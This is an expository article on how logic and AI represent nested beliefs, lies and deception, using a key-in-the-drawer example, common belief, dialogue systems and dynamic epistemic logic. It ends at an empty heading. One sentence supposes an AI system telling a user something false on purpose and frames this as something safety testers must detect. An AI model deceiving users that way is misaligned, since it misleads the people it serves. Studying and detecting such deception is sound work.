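# How artificial agents represent what others believe, and how they deal with deception

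## Beliefs about beliefs, and what counts as deception

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe and want, and to predict from that what they will do. Psychologists study how children acquire it. Logicians and philosophers have worked out ways to write down who believes what, and computer scientists adopted these because programs now deal with people and other programs whose information differs from their own. Deception is the hard case because someone who is deceived has false beliefs about the world and usually about the deceiver too, and an observer has to keep both separate from the facts.

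A nested belief is a belief about a belief. For example, Bob leaves a key in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, Ann takes the key out. When Bob comes back, Ann tells him it is still there. Ann now believes that the key is gone, and Bob believes that it is in the drawer. Ann also believes that Bob believes it is there, and Bob believes that Ann believes it is there too. These last two beliefs are nested, and each further "believes that" adds a level.

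"Belief" here means a state that guides action and inference. Bob's belief is the state that leads him to go to the drawer and to conclude that he need not search Ann's coat. A program has beliefs in the same sense if some state inside it guides its actions and inferences. The logic does not depend on whether any experience accompanies such a state.

### Where will Bob look?

Rakoczy (2022) describes the core of theory of mind as meta-representation, which means representing that other agents represent the world, and how they do so from their own point of view. The usual test is the false-belief task, introduced by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983, which asks where a character will look for an object that was moved without the character seeing. Their abstract, which appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, describes presenting two sketches of this kind to children aged three to nine.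 In the well-known version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and his mother moves it to a drawer. Four- and five-year-olds often correctly answer that Maxi will look in the cupboard.

The belief must be false because, if Ann had left the key alone, a child with no notion of belief could still predict where Bob would look by saying where the key is. Predicting from Bob's belief and predicting from the facts give different answers only when his belief is false. As Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, a correct answer then suggests that the child takes Bob's mental state, not the state of the world, to be the cause of his action. They also point out that the task is difficult for other reasons. The child has to follow two characters, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both the old place and the new one. So a failure is weak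 evidence that the child lacks the concept of belief.

### A picture of who believes what

The standard formal tool is the possible-worlds model. Of all the ways things might be, some match what the agent believes, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of those. The course notes *Logic 2* introduce belief this way, and applying the model to Ann and Bob takes very little formalism.

Let p stand for "the key is in the drawer" and ¬p for its denial. B_a p means "Ann believes p", and B_b p means "Bob believes p". Two boxes represent two possible situations. In the left box, which represents reality, the key is gone. In the right box, the key is in the drawer. From each box, each person has an arrow to every box they consider possible there. Ann's arrow from the left box loops back to it because she has the facts right. Bob's only arrow from the left box goes to the right box because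 he wrongly believes p. Both have loops at the right box because there both would correctly believe that the key is in the drawer.

Bob's arrow from the left box leads to the right box, where p is true, so B_b p holds. Nested beliefs take one arrow per level. For B_a B_b p, Ann's arrow leads back to the left box and Bob's then leads to the right one, where p is true, so Ann believes that Bob believes the key is in the drawer. For B_b B_a p, Bob's arrow leads to the right box and Ann's arrow there loops back to it, so Bob believes that Ann believes the key is in the drawer. No path that begins with Bob's arrow reaches a situation in which Ann is lying. Bob therefore believes that they both believe the key is in the drawer, that they both believe they both believe it, and so on without end.

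Suppose instead that Bob had watched through the window. The model now needs a third box, in which the key is also gone but Bob believes that it is gone. This box is the real situation, and Ann's arrow from it goes to the old left box because she believes Bob has been fooled. The key is in the same place in both boxes, and only the beliefs differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) makes the general point that a model with several agents needs many copies of "the same" world, and that no fixed finite number of worlds is enough to represent every nested attitude.

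### Why belief must leave room for error

If Bob knows p, then p is true, or in symbols K_b p → p. Belief does not follow this rule, because Bob can believe something false. In the picture, the rule puts a loop on every box, because what someone knows can never exclude the situation he is actually in. Bob's arrows for belief have no loop at the left box, and that missing loop represents his false belief. If the loop were added, he would treat both boxes as possible, so he would be unsure rather than wrong and would check the drawer before relying on it. A program that recorded only knowledge could represent Bob as informed or ignorant but never as mistaken, so it could not represent him as deceived.

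With truth gone, the usual rules for belief are these:

- Consistency: ¬B_a(p ∧ ¬p). Ann does not believe a contradiction. Every box must have at least one of her arrows leaving it, since with no arrows to follow she would count as believing everything.
- Access to one's own beliefs: B_a p → B_a B_a p. If Ann believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- Access to one's own non-beliefs: ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p. If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not.
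- Closure: if Ann believes p, and believes that p implies q, then she believes q.

Logicians call the resulting system KD45, and many use it for belief. It is an idealisation, and closure is its least realistic assumption, because an agent that believes the axioms of a mathematical theory would have to believe every theorem. *Logic 2* deals with this by reading B as implicit belief, meaning whatever follows from what the agent believes, whether or not the agent has noticed. Access to one's non-beliefs is also a strong assumption, and it fits the hyper-rational agents of game theory better than it fits people. If a program's beliefs are the entries on a finite list, it can tell that it doesn't believe a statement by searching the list and not finding it, but no search gives the program closure.

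Combining belief with knowledge can also cause a problem, particularly for representing deceived agents. Assume that people believe whatever they know, that their beliefs are consistent, and that anyone who fails to know something knows that he fails to know it. These assumptions sound harmless, but together they imply that nobody can be wrong about something he believes he knows. After Ann's assurance, for example, Bob believes that he knows the key is in the drawer. Suppose he does not know it. Then he knows that he does not know it, and therefore believes that he does not know it. This contradicts his belief that he does know it, and we assumed his beliefs are consistent. So he must know that the key is in the drawer, and since only true things can be known, the key must be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on epistemic logic credits this result to Voorbraak (1993).

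One of the assumptions has to be dropped, and the best candidate seems to be that people always know what they do not know. *Logic 2* argues against it with the example of someone with misleading evidence, who, like Bob, lacks knowledge without knowing that he lacks it. The assumption is common in computer science, so a designer who adds a belief operator to an off-the-shelf logic of knowledge should check that the combination can still represent Bob's situation.

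### Lies, deception and honest error

The two-box picture is the same whether Ann lies to Bob or says nothing, so we can't tell from beliefs alone which she did. We also need a record of what she communicated and what she intended.

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional conditions for a lie: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) expresses these conditions in logic. C_ab p means "Ann communicates p to Bob" and I_a p means "Ann intends that p", so a lie is C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p. The table applies this notation to the key, where q is a true statement that Ann uses to mislead.

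| Term | The key | Core condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Ann believes the key is gone and tells Bob it is in the drawer, so that he will believe it. | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p |
| Deception | Bob trusts her and goes on believing the key is in the drawer. | ¬p ∧ B_b p, and Ann caused the belief on purpose |
| Honest error | Someone else took the key, Ann has not noticed, and she tells Bob it is in the drawer. | C_ab p ∧ B_a p, while p is false |
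| Withholding | Ann watches Bob walk to the drawer and keeps quiet, so that he will not learn the key is gone. | ¬C_ab ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a ¬B_b ¬p |
| Misleading by a true statement | Ann says "I saw you put it in the drawer", so that Bob will conclude it is still there. | C_ab q ∧ B_a q ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_a B_b(q → p) ∧ I_a B_b p |

Whether a statement is a lie depends only on the speaker. If someone has put the key back without Ann knowing, her statement is true and Bob is right to believe it, but she has still lied. Mahon's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery, believing that his comrade is hiding somewhere else, and the comrade turns out to be there. A lie also doesn't have to deceive anyone. If Bob had watched through the window, Ann would still have lied to him, but the lie would not have deceived him.

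Deception has to succeed, but it needs no words. A person who packs a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty deceives the thief if he believes it, though nobody has stated anything. The traditional definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If "causing" means producing a new belief, Ann did not deceive Bob, because he thought the key was in the drawer before she spoke. Later definitions also count causing a false belief to persist. A similar problem arises in the logic of Sakama and colleagues, who define a stricter "lie with an objective". It requires that the speaker does not already believe the hearer holds the desired belief, on the ground that otherwise there is no reason to lie. That requirement seems too strong, because people often lie to stop a useful mistake from being corrected. Their full definition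 of a half-truth includes the same requirement, which the table omits.

A speaker may also make a statement without believing it either true or false, as when someone who never looked in the drawer assures Bob that the key is there. Sakama and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling this bullshit, and they prove that any statement meant to be believed is either sincere, a lie or bullshit. If the key is gone and Bob believes the speaker, this is deception on the definition adopted here: intentionally causing another to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. This definition excludes honest error. Some philosophers do allow for accidental deception, but a definition that included it would be useless for distinguishing deceivers from people who are merely mistaken.

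It is harder to say whether withholding information counts as deception. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception by omission if Ann lets Bob keep a false belief that she could correct. Replying to a related proposal, Mahon argues that withholding information leaves people ignorant rather than mistaken. That works for someone who had no belief about the key, but it does not help much with Bob, who already has a false one. Reasonable people will disagree about whether Ann's silence causes his belief to last, so it is safer to record withholding as a separate category.

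A speaker can also intend to change what the listener believes about the speaker's own beliefs. Suppose a crime boss has worked out that one of his men is an undercover agent, and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss knows the agent won't believe this, since the agent is an informant himself. He wants the agent to believe that the boss believes it, or I_a B_b B_a p, where a is the boss, b is the agent and p is the claim that there are no informants. A system that tracks beliefs about things like keys and informants, but not beliefs about beliefs, will fail to represent why the boss said this.

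Several philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive. They count it as a lie when a guilty witness facing overwhelming evidence says "I did not do it" without expecting anyone to believe him. Don Fallis, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), raises the possible reply that even if they are right, the standard definition, which requires an intent to deceive, may still capture the kind of lie that philosophers mostly care about. The dispute matters little for tracking who has been misled, since the witness misleads no one.

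The traditional definition of lying needs one change for machines. It requires a liar to address someone he takes to be a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on lying lists robots, with goldfish and dogs, among those to whom one cannot lie. Sakama and colleagues let an agent be a human, a robot or a computer program, so on their account one can lie to a program. Deception has no such condition, and anything that can have beliefs can be deceived. Mahon's own requirement that a deceiver work through evidence is worth keeping. It means that drugging someone into a false belief is not deception. By analogy, an intruder who feeds a program a forged camera image deceives it, but one who overwrites its memory does not.

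### Why a program would need any of this

A program that assumes everyone is sincere is simple to build but easy to exploit. Sakama and colleagues cite the agent communication language Arcol, in which agents may assert only what they believe and may assume that others do the same. This makes it unsuitable for electronic commerce or any other negotiation. A buying agent that believes a seller's false claim that "this is my lowest price" will overpay. An assistant has to notice that a user's question rests on a false belief before it can correct that belief. A defender who plants decoy files needs to track whether an intruder has recognized them as decoys. Safety testers who catch an AI system telling a user something false need to know whether the system had the truth available and meant the user to miss it, because ignorance and deception require different fixes. Formal tests for deception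 in AI systems start from the distinction between the two.

A program that deals with Ann and Bob has to record what each believes and which beliefs they share, and update this record when one of them lies or misses an event. Even with little evidence, it has to predict what Bob will do while he suspects nothing, and distinguish Ann's lie from an honest mistake. Its builders have to find out whether it really tracks beliefs, whether it deceives, and how easily others can mislead it.

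## Recording which beliefs are shared and which are one-sided

When Bob asks Ann for "the key", he assumes that she knows which key he means, that she knows he knows, and so on, and he is usually right. Newman (1986), in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking*, argued that people need to attend to separate states of mind only when this assumption fails, as it does in misunderstandings, deceptions and other strategic dealings. A program could also treat most beliefs as shared. It would then need a precise definition of "shared", because a deceiver exploits the difference between what two people share and what one of them thinks they share.

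### Two ways to define shared belief

Suppose Ken and Maggy each believe they are meeting at noon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this is not enough for a common belief. Ken may think Maggy has forgotten, and she may think the same of him.

Logicians write E p for "everyone believes p". For Ann and Bob this means B_a p ∧ B_b p. They write C p for shared belief, which takes in the whole series:

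C p = E p ∧ E E p ∧ E E E p ∧ …

Two agents have a common belief in p when both believe p, both believe that both believe p, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but from then on they all know that they all know.

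Nobody can store an endless list, but a finite equation does the same work:

C p = E(p ∧ C p)

A belief p is shared, written C p, when everyone believes both that p is true and that p is shared. In symbols, C p ↔ E(p ∧ C p), where E means "everyone believes that". The definition is informative even though it refers to itself, because replacing the C p on the right with E(p ∧ C p) gives E(p ∧ E(p ∧ C p)), and each further replacement adds another level of belief about what everyone believes. Logicians call C p a fixed point because substituting it for x in E(p ∧ x) gives C p back.

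The equation has more than one solution. A statement that is never true also satisfies it, because the right-hand side would then require everyone to believe a contradiction, which consistent believers never do. Logicians therefore define C p as the weakest statement that satisfies the equation, called its greatest fixed point.

In the picture with boxes and arrows, C p holds at a box if p is true in every box reachable from it by following any agent's arrows, in any order. A program can check this by following arrows until it finds no new boxes. If there are finitely many boxes, the search ends, and some finite level of the list implies all the deeper ones. The depth of that level depends on the model, so no single number works for every model.

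The list and the equation agree in this model partly because its agents draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe. The logician Jon Barwise compared the two with a third approach, which starts from an environment the parties share. He showed that no two of the three are equivalent without such assumptions. He thought the equation, or fixed point, was the best analysis of the ordinary notion of common knowledge.

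A shared belief can be false. If Ann and Bob both see the key in the drawer and a burglar later takes it, they still share the belief that it is there. The philosopher David Lewis introduced "common knowledge" as a technical term in 1969, but he was analysing belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called the term unfortunate because nothing guarantees that what people hold in common is knowledge, or even true.

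### Why a few levels are not enough

It is tempting to cut the list off after two or three levels and call the result shared belief. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall constructed a series of cases against this. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, asked what Ann has to know before she can ask Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" and count on him to think of the right film. (Their characters happen to be called Ann and Bob too.)

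In the morning, Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*, and they talk about it. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann sees the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film, so she needs to know that he knows about the correction too.

Suppose Bob finds the correction first and circles it in red. Ann later sees the paper and recognises his circle, but Bob doesn't know she has seen it. She knows which film is on and knows that he knows. Bob misunderstands her question anyway, because he thinks she still expects *A Day at the Races* and takes her to mean that film.

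In the next case, Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and later watches, unseen, as Bob reads the marked page. She now knows that he knows that she knows about the correction, but Bob does not know that she saw him. As far as he can tell, she thinks he still expects *A Day at the Races* and would use the phrase to refer to that film. Clark and Marshall add another case, in which Ann catches sight of Bob in a mirror, and explain how the series can be continued indefinitely. Each time Ann has to make sure of something about Bob, he has to make sure of the corresponding thing about her, and she then has to make sure that he can.

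Although these stories show that no finite list guarantees understanding, people wouldn't necessarily be stuck. Most people in Ann's position would ask Bob whether he had heard about the change of film.

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which the missing levels matter even though both players know all the relevant facts. Each player chooses between a safe action and a bold one. The world is in an ordinary state or, with a probability below one half, in a rare one. The numbers below are only for illustration, but the argument needs the loss to be larger than the gain.

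| State | Both play safe | Both play bold | One plays safe, the other bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 each | 0 each | safe player 0, bold player −15 |
| Rare | 0 each | 10 each | safe player 0, bold player −15 |

Only the first player learns the state. If the state is the rare one, her computer automatically e-mails the second player, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

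If the rare state were a shared belief, both could play bold and collect 10. Suppose that the first player plays safe in the ordinary state, as she sensibly would. Then with the e-mail system neither of them ever plays bold, for the following reasons:

- If the second player has received nothing, the state is almost certainly ordinary and the first player is playing safe. Playing bold would cost him 15, so he plays safe.
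- If the first player has sent one message and heard nothing, either her message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (99% of 1%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case he has received nothing and plays safe. So playing bold earns her at best 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 15, or about −2.6. Playing safe earns her 0 in the rare state whatever he does. She plays safe.
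- If the second player has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, it is again slightly more likely that his own message got lost. In that case she is playing safe, for the reason just given, and so he does too.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. After a hundred messages, both players know that the state is the rare one, each knows that the other knows, and so on for about a hundred levels, but they still forgo the 10.

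The result assumes players who can follow such a chain to any length and who expect the same of each other. Real people can't, and an agent with a limited depth of recursion would stop partway. But the game shows that a long list of nested beliefs can support different decisions from a shared belief, so a program should not treat the two as interchangeable. No number of these e-mails would give the players the shared belief they would get from hearing the news together in one phone call.

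### How people come to share a belief

If Ann had to check infinitely many conditions, and each check took a little time, she could never refer to a film. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox. They thought people sometimes check only the first few levels and accept an occasional mistake. In one variant of the newspaper story, the early edition lists two films and the late edition cancels one. Since Ann says "movie" in the singular, Bob can work out what she knows even though a level is missing.

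But they doubted that people normally proceed this way. They wrote that anything more complex than "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows" can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also cited a study in which at most half of the twelve-year-olds could deal with reciprocal thoughts two levels deep, and fewer than a third with three. Yet children of six to eight mostly seem to use phrases such as "the movie" correctly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study required children to talk about nested thoughts, and children may be able to use such thoughts without being able to describe them.

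The alternative is to look for an event that justifies the whole list at once. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention and that he reasons as she does. She can then derive that he knows there is a candle, that he knows she knows, and anything further down the list, though she has no need to. Clark and Marshall adapt a general rule for this from Lewis. Two people mutually know p if some state of affairs G meets three conditions:

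- both have reason to believe that G holds;
- G indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe that G holds;
- G indicates to both of them that p.

Here G is the scene at the table together with Ann's assumptions about Bob. Weaker evidence requires stronger assumptions. For example, two strangers who recognise each other as educated Americans can treat the date of American independence as shared without having discussed it, provided that all educated Americans know it.

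This makes the programmer's work easier. When both parties openly witness something, the program adds one entry, "Ann and Bob share the belief that p", and derives particular levels from it only when needed. But a shared entry can become wrong. Suppose Ann watched Bob put the key in the drawer, and he saw her watching. Bob had good reason to record "we both believe the key is in the drawer", but Ann later removed the key without his knowledge, so his entry is now false.

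Clark and Marshall point out that their definition takes the view of an omniscient observer. A participant can't directly observe what the other person knows, so the most Ann can establish is that *she* knows that she and Bob mutually know p. In terms of belief, a program that takes part in a conversation stores B_a C p or B_b C p, depending on whose part it plays, rather than C p itself, and either of these beliefs can be wrong.

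### One-sided beliefs and the pattern of a deception

A unilateral belief is one that a party holds but that is not shared. It can arise in several ways. As before, p stands for "the key is in the drawer".

| Situation | The key | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ann believes it. | Ann has taken the key, and Bob does not know. | B_a ¬p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p |
| Both believe it, but neither knows that the other does. | Bob has since found the drawer empty and blames a burglar. Ann does not know that he looked. | B_a ¬p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ ¬B_a B_b ¬p ∧ ¬B_b B_a ¬p |
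| Bob wrongly believes that they share it. | Bob told Ann that he had put the key in the drawer, but she was wearing headphones and heard nothing. | B_b C p ∧ ¬B_a p |

A helpful assistant program would have to act differently in each case. If only Ann knows that the key is gone, Bob needs to be told. If both know separately, telling them changes only what they believe about each other, though they may need that to search together. If Ann had her headphones on when Bob told her, he needs to repeat himself but will not think to, because he believes she already knows. Nobody has deceived anyone in that case, so a mistaken belief about what is shared is not in itself a sign of deception.

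When Ann does deceive Bob about the key, and it works, the beliefs are these:

- **B_a ¬p.** Ann believes that the key is gone. Without this, her assurance would be an honest error. A weaker condition, ¬B_a p, would also cover bullshit.
- **B_b p.** Bob believes that the key is in the drawer. This belief will send him there, and since it is false, he is wrong about the world.
- **B_b C p.** Bob believes that he and Ann share the belief. He therefore thinks that she is sincere and has nothing to hide, and sees no reason to watch her or to check what she tells him.
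- **B_a B_b C p.** Ann believes that Bob takes the belief to be shared. She can now predict where he will go, and she knows that she has to keep talking as if the key were in the drawer.

Bob, unlike Ann, mistakes a one-sided situation for a shared one. If Bob's beliefs are consistent and he can tell what he believes, then B_b C p (Bob believes that p is shared) already implies B_b p (Bob believes p). Recording both is still useful, because Bob can keep the second belief after losing the first. He may still believe that the key is in the drawer after he begins to doubt Ann, for instance if he thinks that she is trying to trick him and has failed.

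The two-box picture from the previous section already shows the whole pattern. In it, B_b C p holds because Bob's arrow leads to the right-hand box, where p is true, and no arrow leads out of that box.

Bob's belief that p is shared commits him to an endless list of nested beliefs, few of which are false. He is wrong that the key is in the drawer and that Ann believes it is, but he is right that Ann believes he believes it, and that she believes he believes that she does too. Every statement on the list that includes one of his own beliefs is true, because any path in the picture that includes one of Bob's arrows ends in the right-hand box. This makes the deception hard for him to notice, since checking what Ann expects of him gives the same result as it would if she were honest.

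The pattern is the same whether Ann lies or stays silent, so a program still needs its record of what she said and intended. The belief that B_a B_b C p attributes to Ann can also be false. If Bob watched through the window, Ann still believes that he takes p to be shared, but now she, rather than Bob, is mistaken about what the other believes.

Researchers on story understanding met such situations early because characters in children's stories often deceive one another. *Interacting plans* (Bruce and Newman, 1978) introduced a notation for the plans of two people who affect each other and applied it to a small part of "Hansel and Grethel". *Analysis of Interacting Plans as a Guide to the Understanding of Story* (Bruce, 1979) applied it to a tale about a fox and a rooster. Each diagram in the 1979 paper shows one character's view. A "mutual belief space" contains what that character believes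 both characters accept, and private beliefs lie outside it. If the character sees no conflict or deception, everything fits into the mutual space.

In the tale, the fox finds the rooster in a treetop and invites him home to breakfast, meaning to eat him. Bruce calls the invitation a virtual plan, one that a character wants another to believe in but will not carry out. The rooster accepts and asks whether his friend, who is asleep in the hollow trunk, may come too. The fox, expecting a second rooster, puts his head into the trunk, and the friend, a dog, seizes him by the nose.

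If p is "the fox is offering breakfast", the fox believes ¬p and believes that the rooster takes p to be shared. He is wrong about the rooster, as Ann is about Bob when Bob watches through the window. If p is "the friend is a rooster", all four parts of the pattern hold, with the fox as the victim. One conversation can contain two deceptions in opposite directions, so the program has to attach the pattern to a proposition rather than give each character a single label, "deceiver" or "deceived".

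Computer scientists soon took up the problem in its own right. Gregory Taylor and Stephen Whitehill presented *A Belief Representation for Understanding Deception* (1981) at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Taylor followed it with *Intent to Deceive* (1984), a paper on how to create deceptions.

### How many levels should a program keep?

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault asked in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979) how many levels of belief someone needs to take part in a dialogue. They counted every "believes", including the agent's own. Ann needs two levels to disagree with Bob, because she has to compare her own belief with her belief about his. She needs three to lie to him successfully, because she has to believe that Bob believes that she believes the key is in the drawer. Bob needs four to believe that she has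 lied to him. Cohen and Perrault saw no necessary limit to the number of levels.

That is a reason to use a program with unlimited nesting, which stores beliefs as statements in a logic and runs a theorem prover to see what follows. In *A State-Based Representation for Belief Modelling in Dialogue*, Carletta (1991) called this the most flexible method and recommended it where designers can't tell in advance how deep the reasoning will go. The method is slow because the prover runs after every utterance, even though most utterances change beliefs in predictable ways. Jasper Taylor, a dialogue researcher unconnected with the 1981 paper, wrote such a prover for a simple map-reading task. Taylor reports in *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues* that following a whole dialogue with it took too much computation to be practical.

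Taylor and Jean Carletta had meanwhile tried a program that stored only a few levels of nested belief. *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue* (Taylor and Carletta, 1994) simulated the Map Task, an experiment in which two people have maps of the same terrain that differ in some landmarks and labels. One map shows a route, and its owner has to describe it so that the other person can follow. Each simulated speaker stored what was on the maps, what her partner thought was on them, and what her partner thought she thought was on them. The program worked out any deeper level it needed from these by treating the two most deeply nested kinds of belief as mutually known. Taylor and Carletta also ran the simulation with fewer levels and with more.

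They found a use for each level they kept. In one exchange, the follower doesn't understand a description because he doesn't know where the swamp is. The guide says it is to the left of the waterfall, and the follower can now place that section of the route. The guide can't see that he has understood and may go on explaining. The follower has to distinguish what he knows from what the guide thinks he knows to realise that he should say he has understood.

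Taylor and Carletta could find almost nothing that people would say one level deeper. The obvious candidate was "I'm not sure you believe I have that palm beach." It is hard to imagine someone suspecting that her partner thinks she has misunderstood without also suspecting that she really has. Even then, she could just say that she does have the palm beach. They concluded that cooperative dialogue never requires separate records of deeply nested beliefs, because people who have nothing to hide can always talk about the facts. In later work with Chris Mellish, they found that few existing dialogue systems supported deep nesting, and that those that did seemed to need it only in some cases of deception. They proposed merging "what she thinks I think" and everything deeper into one category. A program without this limit might even communicate worse, since it could produce remarks that no human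 listener would follow.

They made an exception for secrecy and deception. Their example comes from Jasper Taylor's program CYNIC, which plans how others will interpret its intentions. A spy called Sergei tells Natasha that the secret weapon is in Dnepropetrovsk. She replies that it must be there, because he would say so only if he wanted her to think it was in Krasnoyarsk. She believes he told the truth expecting her to take it for a lie. If so, he wants her to believe that the weapon is in Krasnoyarsk, and wants her to believe that he wants her to believe it is in Dnepropetrovsk. The two nested statements name different cities, and a program that merges the deeper levels cannot store them separately.

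Not every deception requires this much. Taylor and Carletta present a series of cases about a secret prototype car and an industrial spy, and the same series is easy to construct with the key. The table shows what each person would store if a single entry held "what the other thinks I think" and every level below it.

| Whose record | Own belief | What the other believes | Everything deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
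| Ann, after lying to an unsuspecting Bob | gone | in the drawer | in the drawer |
| Bob, after secretly watching Ann take the key | gone | gone | in the drawer |
| Ann, after seeing Bob's reflection while he watched, without his noticing | gone | gone | "gone" at the next level, "in the drawer" below it |

The merged entry can represent an ordinary lie, and also a lie that Bob has seen through. It fails only when Ann knows that Bob has caught her and Bob does not know that she knows. Taylor and Carletta accept this failure as long as the speakers are cooperating. In their story about the car, the engineer can no longer tell what "the new Escort" refers to, so she asks, as a real person probably would. If both speakers wanted to hide what they had found out, asking would reveal it, so each would have to keep using the phrase in its innocent sense while watching the other for signs of doubt.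 "Secrecy or deception" is therefore too broad a description of the exception. A few levels are enough to represent someone deceiving an unsuspecting agent, but more are needed when people start to conceal what they know about each other's deceptions.

Transcripts of real conversation also suggest that deep nesting is rare. Lee and Wilks report in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* that Lee studied collections of dialogues and found no exchange that needed more than two levels of nesting. Speakers sometimes wrongly assumed that something was common to both, but they quickly fixed the mistake with corrections and repetitions. This is good evidence about people who want to understand each other, but much weaker evidence about fraud or interrogation, where one party has reason not to correct the other's mistake.

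McEleney (2006), in *Mutuality*, gives a plausible reason for the pattern. His dialogue planner needs as many levels as its plan has steps, but in most of his examples every second level is almost identical. Both speakers hear every remark, so each remark changes the levels together. He expected the levels to diverge once agents also act in the physical world, where one may miss what another has done. For example, Bob was out of the house when Ann took the key.

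Lee and Wilks preferred to build levels of nested belief only when a dialogue requires them. Their program, ViewGen, has no entry for shared belief. To work out what John believes about the shape of the earth, it copies its own belief into its model of John unless it has evidence that he believes something else. To work out what John thinks Mary believes, it repeats the procedure inside its model of John. It can build any number of levels this way.

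The copying rule is risky where there are secrets. Bob's belief that the key is in the drawer stops the program from crediting him with Ann's belief that it is gone. But if Ann has hidden a letter that Bob has never heard of, he has no contrary belief, so the program will wrongly credit him with knowing about the letter too. A designer who expects secrets would have to add a check on whether Bob could have learned of the letter.

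These designs can also be combined. Carletta proposed linking a simple, fast record of beliefs to a fuller one that the program consults when it has to reason in more depth. The merged entry can serve as the signal to switch. In Taylor's version, that entry becomes undefined as soon as there is evidence that the deeper levels disagree. A cooperative program can then ask a question, while one that has reason to suspect concealment can start recording the levels separately. A program playing Ann will get this signal if it sees Bob in the mirror, but one playing Bob that has seen nothing will not, because all the entries in his record agree.

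## Updating beliefs after a lie or a hidden event

A program has to work out the two-box picture of Ann and Bob from what everyone believed beforehand and what has happened since. It can do this with dynamic epistemic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes as the study of logics of model change. To find out what Bob believes after an event, the program updates the picture and then follows Bob's arrows in the new version.

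### Combining a picture with an event

The logicians Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki worked out a general method in 1998. They saw that people can be unsure or wrong about events in the same way as about situations, so one kind of diagram can represent both. In an event model, the boxes stand for events, and each event has a precondition that must hold for it to happen. Bob's arrow from event e to event f means that when e happens, he thinks f may be happening. Later work let events change facts as well as beliefs, which is necessary for modeling the key story because Ann moves the key.

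A calculation called the product update combines the picture with the event model:

- Pair every box in the old picture with every event whose precondition holds there. Each pair is a box in the new picture.
- Copy the facts from the old box, then make any changes that the event brings about.
- Give an agent an arrow from one pair to another if the agent had an arrow between the two old boxes and also has one between the two events.

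Before Ann touches the key, she and Bob share the belief that it is in the drawer. The old picture therefore has a single box, w, where p ("the key is in the drawer") is true, and Ann and Bob each have a loop at w. The event model has two events.

| Event | Precondition | Effect | Ann takes it to be | Bob takes it to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | p | p becomes false | take | nothing |
| nothing | none | none | nothing | nothing |

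Both events can happen at w, so the new picture has two boxes. In (w, take), the real situation, the key is gone, and in (w, nothing) it is in the drawer. Ann had a loop at w and has a loop at "take", so she has a loop at (w, take). Bob also had a loop at w, but his arrow from "take" leads to "nothing", so his arrow from (w, take) leads to (w, nothing). Both have loops at (w, nothing). This is the two-box picture, so the four-part pattern of deception holds. Bob's arrow from the real box leads to a box where the only arrows are loops, which gives B_b p and B_b C p. Ann's arrow stays at the real box, which gives B_a ¬p and B_a B_b C p.

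None of Bob's arrows ends at (w, take), so he does not consider the situation he is really in to be possible. Before Ann acted, his arrow led to the real situation. It no longer does, because the world changed and Bob, who saw and heard nothing, assumed that nothing had happened.

The result is different if Bob allows for what Ann might do. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses a standard example in which Anne may or may not read a letter that settles whether p is true. Bob can't tell whether she left it closed, read that p or read that ¬p, so his arrows lead to all three events, including the real one. If Bob also allowed for Ann taking the key, his arrows from "take" would lead to both events, and he would come home unsure whether she had taken it.

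Bob can also notice an event and be wrong about what it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a private message that p, which the others mistake for a private message that ¬p. They end up wrong about both p and what the recipient now believes. The event model for this needs three events: the real message, the one the others imagine, and the "nothing" they think everyone else observed.

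For a longer story, the program applies one event model after another. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) does this for the Sally-Anne task, a false-belief test much like the story of Maxi and his chocolate. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally returns. Sally sees every event except Anne's move, and Anne sees them all. After the four updates, the program finds that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

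### How a lie differs from a truthful statement

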